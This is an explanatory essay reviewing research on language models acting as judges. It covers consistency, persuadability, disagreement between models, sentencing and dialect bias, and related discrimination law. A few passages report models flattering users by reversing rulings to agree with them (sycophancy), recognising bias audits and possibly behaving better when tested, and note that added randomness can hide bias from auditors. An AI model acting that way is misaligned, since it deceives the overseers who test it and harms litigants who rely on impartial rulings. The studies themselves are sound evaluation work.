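In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the appeal was adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

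The experiment had four versions. The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not. Comparing the versions separates the effect of sympathy from the effect of precedent. Suppose a judge upholds 90 percent of decisions that fit precedent and 10 percent of those that don't, however the file portrays the defendant. Precedent then changes the rate of upheld decisions by 80 percentage points, and sympathy has no effect.

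Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy hardly affected them, while the opposite was true of the judges. The students behaved much like GPT-4o. They followed precedent about 85 percent of the time and the model did so over 90 percent of the time, according to Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*. Posner and Saran tried prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success.

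The 31 judges were split among four versions, with only about eight per version, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. Running GPT-4o many times does not solve this problem, because it only measures one decision-maker more precisely.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The case concerned a passenger injured in a car accident after a friend offered a lift. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, the lawsuit was in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

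Courts use either a rule or a standard to decide which state's law applies. Under a rule, the court might apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Under a standard, it might apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which leaves the judge more to weigh. The experiment varied whether the court had a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were and where the accident happened.

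GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 percent of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. There were only two possible answers, so the judges did about as well as chance. With so few judges, their true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 65 percent.

If every judge had applied Kansas law in every version, they would all have agreed with one another and still been right about half the time, so a score near 50 percent does not by itself show that the judges were inconsistent. But in an April 2026 lecture, Posner described the judges' outcomes as inconsistent and said some judges had made factual or legal errors (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

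The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference could be due to chance. The choice between rule and standard made no difference for GPT-5. According to passages of the paper quoted by users of the forum Hacker News, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, also always followed the law, while some other language models did not always do so. The paper counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that such departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness", because a standard gives judges some discretion.

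One Hacker News user objected that federal judges leave technical questions like this one to their clerks, who write memos on them. If so, the experiment compared GPT-5 with judges working without their clerks. Another user wondered whether GPT-5 had seen the original study during training. GPT-5's performance on a choice-of-law problem with one right answer is also little evidence of how it would handle sentencing, where many sentences may be lawful.

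### When a judge should depart from the rule

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also found that GPT-4o decided much as the law students did. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they argue, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals.

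That argument is not very strong. Professional judges may be better than students overall without being right to let sympathy affect this appeal. The sympathetic details described the defendant, while the legal question stayed the same. If judges find it easier to sympathise with people who resemble them, sympathy could even be a source of discrimination, and ignoring it would be an improvement. (A model that ignores a sympathetic portrait may still respond to race or sex, which researchers have tested separately with Chinese case files.)

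The trial judge's refusal to follow the crack cocaine guidelines in *Kimbrough* is a better example of a useful departure. A judge who always followed the guidelines would have reproduced all the unfairness of the 100-to-1 ratio. Departures therefore seem most valuable when the rule is bad, and least valuable when they depend on which defendant the judge likes. Neither experiment tested whether the judges could tell these situations apart.

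Posner also attributes the models' formalism to their learning law from published opinions, which justify decisions by legal rules and seldom mention a judge's other motives. He calls this the "official story" of law. If he is right, a model trained on opinions may learn more about how judges defend their decisions than about how they make them.

### Asking the same question again

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation and normally draws one at random, so a second run can produce a different answer. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always take the most probable continuation.

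A language model can give different answers to the same legal question even with its temperature set to zero. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 US appeals on which the judges had disagreed, and asked three models from 2024 who should win. They asked each model every question 20 times at that setting, with identical text. Claude 3.5 gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

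The researchers could not establish the cause because the models are proprietary, but they suggest that the hardware may be responsible. Computers round off their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two continuations are almost equally probable, this difference could change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reasoning would follow from that choice. A legal expert who compared conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently.

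These percentages make the models look less consistent than they were, because a single differing answer in 20 runs counts as instability. If a model favours one party 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one conflicting answer in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Yet two runs would disagree only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of the time. The questions were also hard by design, since judges had disagreed about all of them.

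Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 different phrasings, and got conflicting answers. He concluded that the judgments of language models are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) likewise found that changing the format of a question changed how models interpreted legal texts.

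Kieffaber and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's criticism and recommend a different kind of AI, a classifier they built called Arbitrus. They report that it gave the same answer to every phrasing in a smaller version of Choi's test. They are promoting their own product, and consistency is only part of what a court needs, since the discriminatory admissions program at St George's would have passed a similar test. But they define a judge's highest goal as "amendable consistency", and consistency is much less dangerous when people can find and correct faults in the rule being applied.

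Rewording seems to matter less when the documents point strongly to one answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, published in August 2026, the models agreed closely when predicting a term that researchers had removed from a real contract. They were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for experienced lawyers.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the interpretation of legal texts to 16 commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School, she found that a sentence such as "Red is the best color in the world" could influence whether a model called a tomato a vegetable. Answers also changed over a few months.

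An AI company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If a court used such a product, two defendants with identical files might face different rules because one had an earlier hearing. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), which tests whether models use the law of the right period, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reassigned existing model names to a newer model on 24 April 2026. A court could avoid this problem by keeping a fixed copy of one model, but it would need control over the software or a contract guaranteeing that the model would stay the same.

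### Better arguments

A judge should listen to both sides, so the better advocate may be able to influence the decision. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this influence on language models in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeals with split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, another model received the facts and one argument for each party, always from different advocates, and decided who should win.

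Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge model, and between 63 and over 90 percent of the time in the most lopsided pairings.

The researchers tested 20 judge models or settings, five of which are shown in the table. In some trials, they swapped the order of the parties and arguments. They also checked how consistently the models answered when given no arguments.

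| Judge model | Stronger advocate's wins, most lopsided pairing | Ruling changed when the order was reversed | Most common answer, no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025), then 3.1 Pro (2026) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning (2025) | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning (2025) | 63% | 58% | 72% |

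The table lists two versions of Gemini because Google withdrew the first before the follow-up tests, and a change like that would trouble a court.

GPT-5 nano appears the hardest to sway, but this is probably because it often failed to tell a good argument from a bad one. Reversing the order changed its ruling more than half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore warn against treating low persuadability as a sign of independent judgment.

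They also conclude that order substantially affects the rulings. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doubtful for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because some rulings would have changed on a second run anyway. If a model gives its usual answer 97 percent of the time, two runs disagree about 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 6 percent of the time, well below the 18 percent for Claude. At 92 percent, two runs could disagree up to 15 percent of the time, more than Gemini's 11 percent. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured steadiness without arguments. Wills cites research in which the order of evidence also influenced legal professionals, including judges.

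Some of the persuasion was legitimate, since a lawyer who finds a point that nobody else noticed should do better. When an advocate model argued against itself, the side given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The judge models were therefore responding at least partly to legal content.

Two tenants with equally strong cases may submit very different arguments because only one can afford a lawyer or a better AI tool. A court's model could apply the same rule to both and still favour the richer tenant, and where wealth differs by race, the results would also differ by race. Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* reports that the researchers raised the same concern about access to justice. Human courts have this problem too, and the study did not test whether human judges would have been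 easier or harder to persuade.

One-sided hearings may be riskier. Suttle and Lillis first asked each model to decide without arguments, then showed it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 11 percent of the time when the new prompt left out its first answer, but 55 percent of the time when the prompt included that answer before the opposing argument. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 switched less often when the prompt included its first answer, 11 percent of the time compared with 17 percent without it. A court that let a losing party reply to a draft ruling might therefore get quite different results from different models.

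### Models that disagree with each other

The choice of model can affect a decision more than anything in the case. John Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. Legal scholars have long debated this question. A supplier who has promised goods to one customer may get a better offer from another, and could break the first contract, compensate the first customer in full and still make more money. Some scholars see nothing wrong with this because they consider a contract to be, in effect, a choice between performing and paying. Others think a promise is a moral commitment.

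Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that in the baseline cases GPT-5 recommended breach 100 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. All three models, which date from 2025, correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract became profitable, so they did not disagree about the arithmetic.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were each highly consistent but gave opposite advice. The gap of 96 percentage points between them is slightly wider than the gap between the most and least generous asylum judges in San Francisco. If each court chose its own model, a litigant's outcome could depend on which software the court had bought instead of which judge heard the case.

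The models were advising a business, however, not deciding a lawsuit. A court that found a breach would normally award damages regardless of which philosophy it preferred, so models might disagree less as judges. Small changes to the task also had large effects. When the prompt told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose their models and prompts and businesses consider naming a "model of record" in the contract.

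On other questions, models agree with each other more than with the courts. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 appeals, GPT-4o chose the real winner 53.9 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 did so 52.9 percent. The two models agreed on 79 percent of their answers, compared with about half if their mistakes had been unrelated. These figures imply that both chose the losing party about 36 percent of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have learned from similar legal texts, or that the summaries favoured one side by accident.

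### Many courts using one model

Courts could avoid getting different answers from different models by all using the same one. This may happen without anyone planning it, since surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some way, and only a few companies make the leading models.

Courts that all followed one model would agree more often, but they would also share its errors. Suppose ten courts face the same new legal question, and each has a 20 percent chance of getting it wrong. If they decide separately, two will be wrong on average, and it is almost impossible that all ten will be. If they all follow one model that has the same chance of error, the average is still two, but they all give the same answer, so there is a 20 percent chance that all ten will be wrong.

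Separate decisions also make mistakes easier to notice. In this example, at least two of the ten courts would disagree about 89 percent of the time, and a higher court can see from the disagreement that there is something to resolve. Settling conflicts over federal law is one of the main jobs of the US Supreme Court. If all ten courts relied on one model and it made a mistake, there would be no conflict to settle.

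Appeals would offer less protection too. Three judges who decide independently, each with a 20 percent chance of error, will reach a wrong majority only 10.4 percent of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If all three follow the same model, the chance goes back up to 20 percent. Real judges share training and precedents, so their errors are not fully independent and the true loss would be smaller.

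A shared model may also settle questions that ought to stay open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of a park that bans vehicles, where judges might disagree about whether the ban covers an ambulance. If a model gives a single answer, people may overlook the other readings and mistake a choice between them for a fact about language. Supporters reply that a single answer would at least stop judges from picking whichever dictionary suits them.

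People with unusual cases probably have the most to lose if every court uses the same model. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the models were nearly perfect when the missing contract term was commercially normal, but only about 60 percent accurate when the parties had agreed on something idiosyncratic. Even then, they were more accurate than any group of human readers. But the human readers differed more from one another, so someone with an unusual contract had some chance of finding a reader who understood it. If the one model used by every court misread that contract, the parties would get the same mistaken reading wherever they sued.

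The same concentration makes problems easier to fix. Auditors would have one model to test, and a correction would reach every court at once, as the change to the crack cocaine ratio did in 2010. Courts could also check important rulings with a second model from another company. This would help on questions like breach of contract, where models differ. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 chose the same losing party so often that a second model's agreement may add little reassurance.

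## Chinese case files with one fact changed

In 2025, researchers asked 16 language models to sentence the defendants in real Chinese criminal cases, changing one legally irrelevant fact at a time. Almost every model's sentences varied systematically with facts such as the defendant's savings or the judge's age. The more consistent models also had more detectable biases. The most likely reason is that random variation makes a bias harder to detect, so a court could make a model look fairer by making it more erratic.

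### How the test works

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, began with 1,100 criminal judgments and a list of 65 facts that should make no difference to a sentence. Twenty-five concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or savings. The other 40 concern the procedure, such as the judge's religion, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The facts have 161 possible values in total, and the team wrote each value into each of the 1,100 cases to produce 177,100 files, a collection they call JudiFair.

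Some of the facts matter legally in certain cases. Occupation is relevant to a charge of taking bribes, for example, so the team left such cases out when it tested occupation.

The prompt instructed the model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to reply with only a sentence length in months. A short statement such as "Defendant is female" supplied the fact being tested, and the rest of the file stayed the same. Collier ran the same counterfactual test at St George's on a much smaller scale, with one application form.

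Inconsistency, one of the team's three measures, is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes at all when the fact changes. A model that adds a month to every woman's sentence will have high inconsistency, but so will one that answers at random. A model that applies a rule uniformly can still have high inconsistency, because a file with one fact changed is a different input.

Bias is a change in a particular direction. The team estimated it separately for each model and each fact with a regression:

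ln(sentence + 1) = constant + effect of the changed fact + case effect + error

The case effect, or fixed effect, is a separate number for each judgment. It accounts for everything that stays the same across the versions of a case, such as the crime and the evidence, so the regression compares only versions of the same case. When a fact has only two values, this means subtracting the log of one sentence's length from the log of the other's in each case and averaging the differences.

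Suppose a model sentences a man to 60 months and a woman to 66 in one case, and a man to 12 months and a woman to 13 in another. Adding one month to each sentence and taking logs gives differences of ln 67 − ln 61 = 0.094 and ln 14 − ln 13 = 0.074. Their average is 0.084, so the women's sentences are about 9 percent longer.

The team counted an effect as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10 percent of the time. They made 96 comparisons for each model (161 values minus one reference value for each of the 65 facts), so about 10 would look significant by chance. So they also tested whether each model had more significant effects than chance could explain.

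The third measure is unequal accuracy, or "imbalanced inaccuracy" in the paper. It measures whether the size of the model's error, relative to the sentences real judges gave, depends on the changed fact. In the paper's illustration, the real sentence is 150 months for both sexes, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. That model is biased against women but equally accurate for both sexes, because it is off by 50 months for each.

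### Results for 15 models

The main results come from 15 of the models at temperature 0, the least random setting. Hu and colleagues report that average inconsistency was above 15 percent. Their figures for the individual models average 21 percent, but two models, LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1-32B, raise that average because they changed their answers in more than half of cases. The other 13 models average 15 percent.

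Fourteen of the 15 models were significantly biased on more facts than chance could explain. On average, 26 of the 65 facts had a significant effect. Fourteen models also had significantly unequal accuracy, but this may add little to the finding of bias, because the court's actual sentence stays the same when the researchers change a fact. If a model is already too harsh, anything that makes it harsher also makes it less accurate.

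The models seem to have been too harsh in many cases. Their average error was about 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219 percent. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 percent, so the models must often have given sentences far longer than the real ones. Most of the significant biases changed sentences by less than 10 percent. Even without bias, these models would have been much too inaccurate for a court to use.

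Newer and larger models were not significantly less biased, and neither American nor Chinese models had a consistent advantage. But all the models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and a comparison across one year is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The largest model, DeepSeek V3, was also missing from the runs at temperature 0.

### Do the models copy Chinese judges?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the biases tend to mirror those of real judges. They say that models generally treated women more leniently and people with rural household registration more harshly. China's registration system ties residents to a place. A 2018 study by Jize Jiang and Kai Kuang had found that courts penalised migrants from the countryside.

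The paper's detailed results give only weak support for this. Glm 4 and Phi 4 did give women sentences about 3 percent shorter, but at least six models gave women longer ones, by as much as 11 percent for Gemini Flash 1.5. The test of household registration compared locals with people from another province, not rural with urban people. Glm 4 and Phi 4 gave people from another province sentences about 1 percent longer, while Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 gave them sentences about 2 percent shorter.

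The same six models that were harsher on women also gave ethnic minority defendants sentences 6 to 13 percent shorter than those of Han Chinese defendants. This combination is odd, and both effects may reflect a quirk in how the team prepared the files.

Court level is a better example of a pattern that models could have learned from judgments. At least ten models gave sentences 2 to 10 percent longer when a high court rather than a primary court heard the case. Higher courts usually handle more serious crimes, so a model could learn to associate them with long sentences, but in JudiFair the crime was the same whichever court heard it. Most of the models with a significant effect also gave longer sentences to defendants detained or restricted before trial.

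Other biases can't have come directly from court records. When the file said that the presiding judge had no savings, LFM 7B gave sentences 40 percent shorter than when it said the judge had a million yuan. In the same comparison, Gemini Flash 1.5 gave sentences 12 percent longer. Judgments don't normally mention the judge's savings, so the models must have picked up these associations elsewhere or reacted unpredictably to an odd statement.

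### Why more consistent models looked more biased

Among the 15 models, the more consistent ones had more significant biases, and so did the more accurate ones. This would weaken the case for AI judges if consistency or accuracy itself caused bias. Hu and colleagues suggest two other explanations: models may absorb bias as they learn how judges sentence, and randomness in a model's output may hide biases it still has.

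The second explanation follows from how the team counted biases. Suppose two models both give women sentences 3 percent longer on average. In the steadier model, the difference between the two versions of a case has a standard deviation of 20 percent. Averaged over 1,100 cases, that leaves an uncertainty of 20 / √1,100 = 0.6 percent, so the bias is five times the uncertainty and statistically significant. In the more erratic model, the standard deviation is 80 percent and the uncertainty is 2.4 percent. The same bias is then 1.2 times the uncertainty and could easily be chance, so the team would count a bias only in the steadier model.

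The best evidence comes from 12 models that the team ran at both temperature 0 and temperature 1, which adds randomness. The averages below come from the paper's figures for each model.

| Average of 12 models | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the answer changed | 23% | 68% |
| Facts with a significant effect, out of 65 | 26 | 15 |
| Error against the real sentence | 65 months | 64 months |

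Inconsistency tripled and the number of significant biases fell by about two-fifths, while accuracy hardly changed. A second tally in the appendix gives slightly higher counts at temperature 1. Phi 4 went from 39 significant biases, the most of any model, to 12. Each model's training is the same at both temperatures, so differences in training can't explain the drop in biases.

The sizes of the biases also fit this explanation. If scatter hides small effects, only large ones should reach significance in an erratic model. The smallest significant effect in DeepSeek R1-32B was about 3 percent, compared with 1 percent in the much steadier Gemini Flash 1.5.

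The link between consistency and bias also depends heavily on two models. The correlation between inconsistency and the number of biases is −0.62 across all 15 models, but only −0.24 without LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1-32B. With 13 models, a correlation that small could easily be chance.

The link with accuracy is more robust. More accurate models tended to have more biases, with a correlation of −0.70 between a model's average error and its number of biases. The correlation is still −0.65 without the two erratic models, but leaving out Phi 4 as well weakens it to −0.46, which could be chance. It is plausible that the models absorbed some prejudice, since any model that copies past decisions can copy the prejudice in them, as the program at St George's did. But DeepSeek R1-32B and Phi 4 were the two most accurate models, with errors of 46 and 48 months, and DeepSeek R1-32B had 22 significant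 biases while Phi 4 had 39. The main difference between them was that DeepSeek R1-32B was three times as inconsistent.

Accuracy and bias could also rise together because some models respond more to what is in the file. A model that gave everyone 36 months would be consistent and unbiased, but badly wrong about most cases. Responding to the details can bring a model closer to the real sentences, but it also creates more opportunities to respond to details that should not matter.

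Counting significant biases is therefore a poor way to choose a model for a court. LFM 40B, the only one of the 15 models that passed the test for bias, changed its answer in 59 percent of cases and had the largest average error, 111 months. A better comparison would run each file many times, average the answers and report how large each bias is. Raising the temperature would help a biased model pass an audit, but it would expose defendants to random variation as well as the existing bias.

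### Limits of the experiment

JudiFair covers one legal system, and its models were mostly small or mid-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Asking for a sentence without an explanation kept the prompts simple but may have made the answers worse. The one reasoning model in the main runs, DeepSeek R1-32B, did not have significantly fewer problems than the others. Hu and colleagues did not systematically test more advanced prompts, such as asking a model to work through the case first.

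The added statements may also have been too conspicuous. Files rarely mention a judge's savings or sexual orientation, and a person who read such a fact would assume it was there for a reason. The prompt instructed the model to rely on the added statement wherever it contradicted the rest of the file. Some of the effects might be smaller if the files mentioned the same facts only in passing.

### Dialect as a sign of race

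A case file can indicate a defendant's race without mentioning it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied this with a dialect, African American English. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in this dialect and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked about the writers.

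The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they also chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Texts in other dialects and texts with errors did not produce the same stereotypes, so a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

When the researchers mentioned race openly, the models' descriptions were much more favourable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback, produced only positive stereotypes about African Americans and only negative ones about speakers of the dialect. A counterfactual test that replaced "Black" with "white" in a file would not have detected this bias, because the defendant's words would still have been a proxy for race.

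Newer models still make this association. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and all rated text in African American English as less professional and its writers as less educated. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11.

One cause may be how developers train chatbots. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give lower scores to text in African American English.

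The gap can also grow when a model compares people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 dialect tweets and their standard English equivalents for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The bias was larger when a model rated both versions together than separately. This could matter in a lawsuit, where a judge weighs one party's account against the other's.

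Kondapally and colleagues then trained a model to give both versions the same score. That reduced the gap for some traits, but the improvement was less reliable when the model was given the texts side by side. Both newer studies measured ratings of people and their writing, so they don't show how much the bias would add to a defendant's sentence.

### Victims and prestige

Bias in a language model matters less if human judges would be worse. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with results from earlier experiments and cases involving people. One test measured the tendency to see victims as more moral than other people. The models rated the character of a student whose classmate had borrowed her iPad, and in one version the classmate broke it. The student's own behavior was the same, so her rating should not have changed.

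The other tests were about prestige. They varied whether an employer accused of discrimination was a prestigious company, whether a person who stole from patients was a doctor or a receptionist, and whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State.

| Effect | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a victim's moral rating (9-point scale) | 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| Damages from a prestigious company, relative to an ordinary one | 3 times | 1.6 to 3 times |
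| Extra prison time for the doctor | 8 months | −3 to 13 months |
| Rise in likelihood of a death sentence with the less prestigious expert (10-point scale) | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

Prestige mostly affected the models' judgments less than people's, and the models showed at least as strong a tendency to judge victims favourably. DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception on prestige, giving the doctor about 13 months more than the receptionist. People also tend to rate a victim of sexual assault less favourably if she had consented to intimacy earlier in the encounter. Liu found no such penalty in the models, but the two models that rated both versions gave the victim 9 out of 9 each time, so the result may partly reflect the scale's upper limit.

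With only ten answers per prompt, random variation can also look like bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded an average of $24.3 million against the ordinary company and $74.5 million against the prestigious one, about three times as much. One award was $325 million. It must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one total only $243 million. Without it, the other nine awards against the prestigious company average about $47 million, or 1.9 times the average against the ordinary one.

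### Mixed results from newer models

Some newer experiments have found little or no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which the applications differed only by name. They fixed their main test before collecting the data, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The method could detect bias, because it picked up differences that the researchers had planted.

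This is good evidence that the five models did not discriminate much by name in that experiment. It is weaker evidence about real use, because the models nearly always detected obvious audits. When two applications differed in only one detail, the models rated them as tied whether the detail was race or a hobby. Unlike Amazon's ranking tool, a language model might behave better because it has detected a test.

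Results also depend on which sign of race researchers use. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different signs of the same group, such as a name or a dialect, changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the choice of sign could even reverse the direction of the bias. A study that finds no bias by name therefore doesn't contradict other researchers' findings of bias by dialect.

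Naming a person's race openly also has mixed effects. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on emergency calls, with and without a description of the suspect as a Black man. The description had no overall effect in three of the five scenarios, including a stabbing and a street fight. It made the models treat a call about a drunk man outside a bar as slightly more urgent in English, but not significantly so in Mandarin. In the remaining scenario, it made them treat the call as less urgent.

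For *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 recent models play jurors and collected 432,000 verdicts. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own. But Wu had given each model a juror's biography and political views to act out, so the result mainly shows that models can imitate biased jurors. It does not show that they would be biased if a court asked them to be impartial.

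None of these newer studies repeated JudiFair's sentencing test, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 would do better on it. Models can often recognise a test, so a new version would ideally place the changed fact where a real file would mention it. It would also need to vary both the explicit labels that JudiFair used and indirect signs of a group, such as dialect.

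## How courts and legislators treat uniformly applied tools

In much employment and public law, an organisation can't defeat a discrimination claim just by showing that it applied the same rule to everyone. Courts also ask whether the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and whether there is a good enough reason for it. American criminal courts are a major exception, since a defendant who relies on the US Constitution usually has to prove that somebody meant to discriminate. American law also makes a biased model hard to repair, because a correction based on race may itself be unlawful.

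### A diploma and two aptitude tests

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which requires no such motive. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971.

At a Duke Power station in North Carolina, Black employees had worked only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company began requiring new applicants for the other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. White applicants had to meet the same requirements, but in the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of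 white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included these two.

An appeals court had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against the company, because the Civil Rights Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power could have kept its requirements if they had predicted who would do the job well, but employees who had never met those requirements were performing satisfactorily.

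Congress wrote this approach into the statute in 1991. An employee first shows that a practice causes a disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The employee can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would serve the employer equally well but that the employer refuses to adopt. This last step suits models because a developer can train several and compare them. The health-cost study compared models trained on three different targets. An employee suing over a hiring model would want similar evidence that a fairer version works about as well.

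European law calls the equivalent idea indirect discrimination, which arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered psychological tests used to help decide which children went to special schools. All children took the same kind of test, but in the city of Ostrava a Roma child was 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to end up in a special school. The court accepted statistics as evidence, noted that the tests had been designed for the majority population, and found discrimination without proof of intent.

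A criminal defendant in the United States has a much harder task. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a law does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, in which the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, after adjusting for other factors. The court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him 5-4 because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Federal appeals courts upheld the 100-to-1 crack cocaine ratio for much the same reason. A model has no purpose of its own, so a defendant would have to prove that the people who built it or chose to use it had a discriminatory purpose.

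### Loomis and the COMPAS warnings

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

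In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of his arguments.

He said he could not check the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its formula secret. The court replied that he could check the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he was free to argue that the resulting scores were wrong. Checking the inputs would help a defendant whose record contained a mistake, but not one whose score gave too much weight to a correct record. Nobody could have discovered from one defendant's answers, for example, that the version used in Florida overstated women's risk.

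Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score had decided the case. It quoted the state's explanation that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court expected judges to disregard a score that did not fit the defendant.

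Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took sex into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. The court held that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, so considering sex served accuracy and not a discriminatory purpose. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, although the state had statistics to support the difference. But he had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether accurate statistics were enough to justify treating men and women differently.

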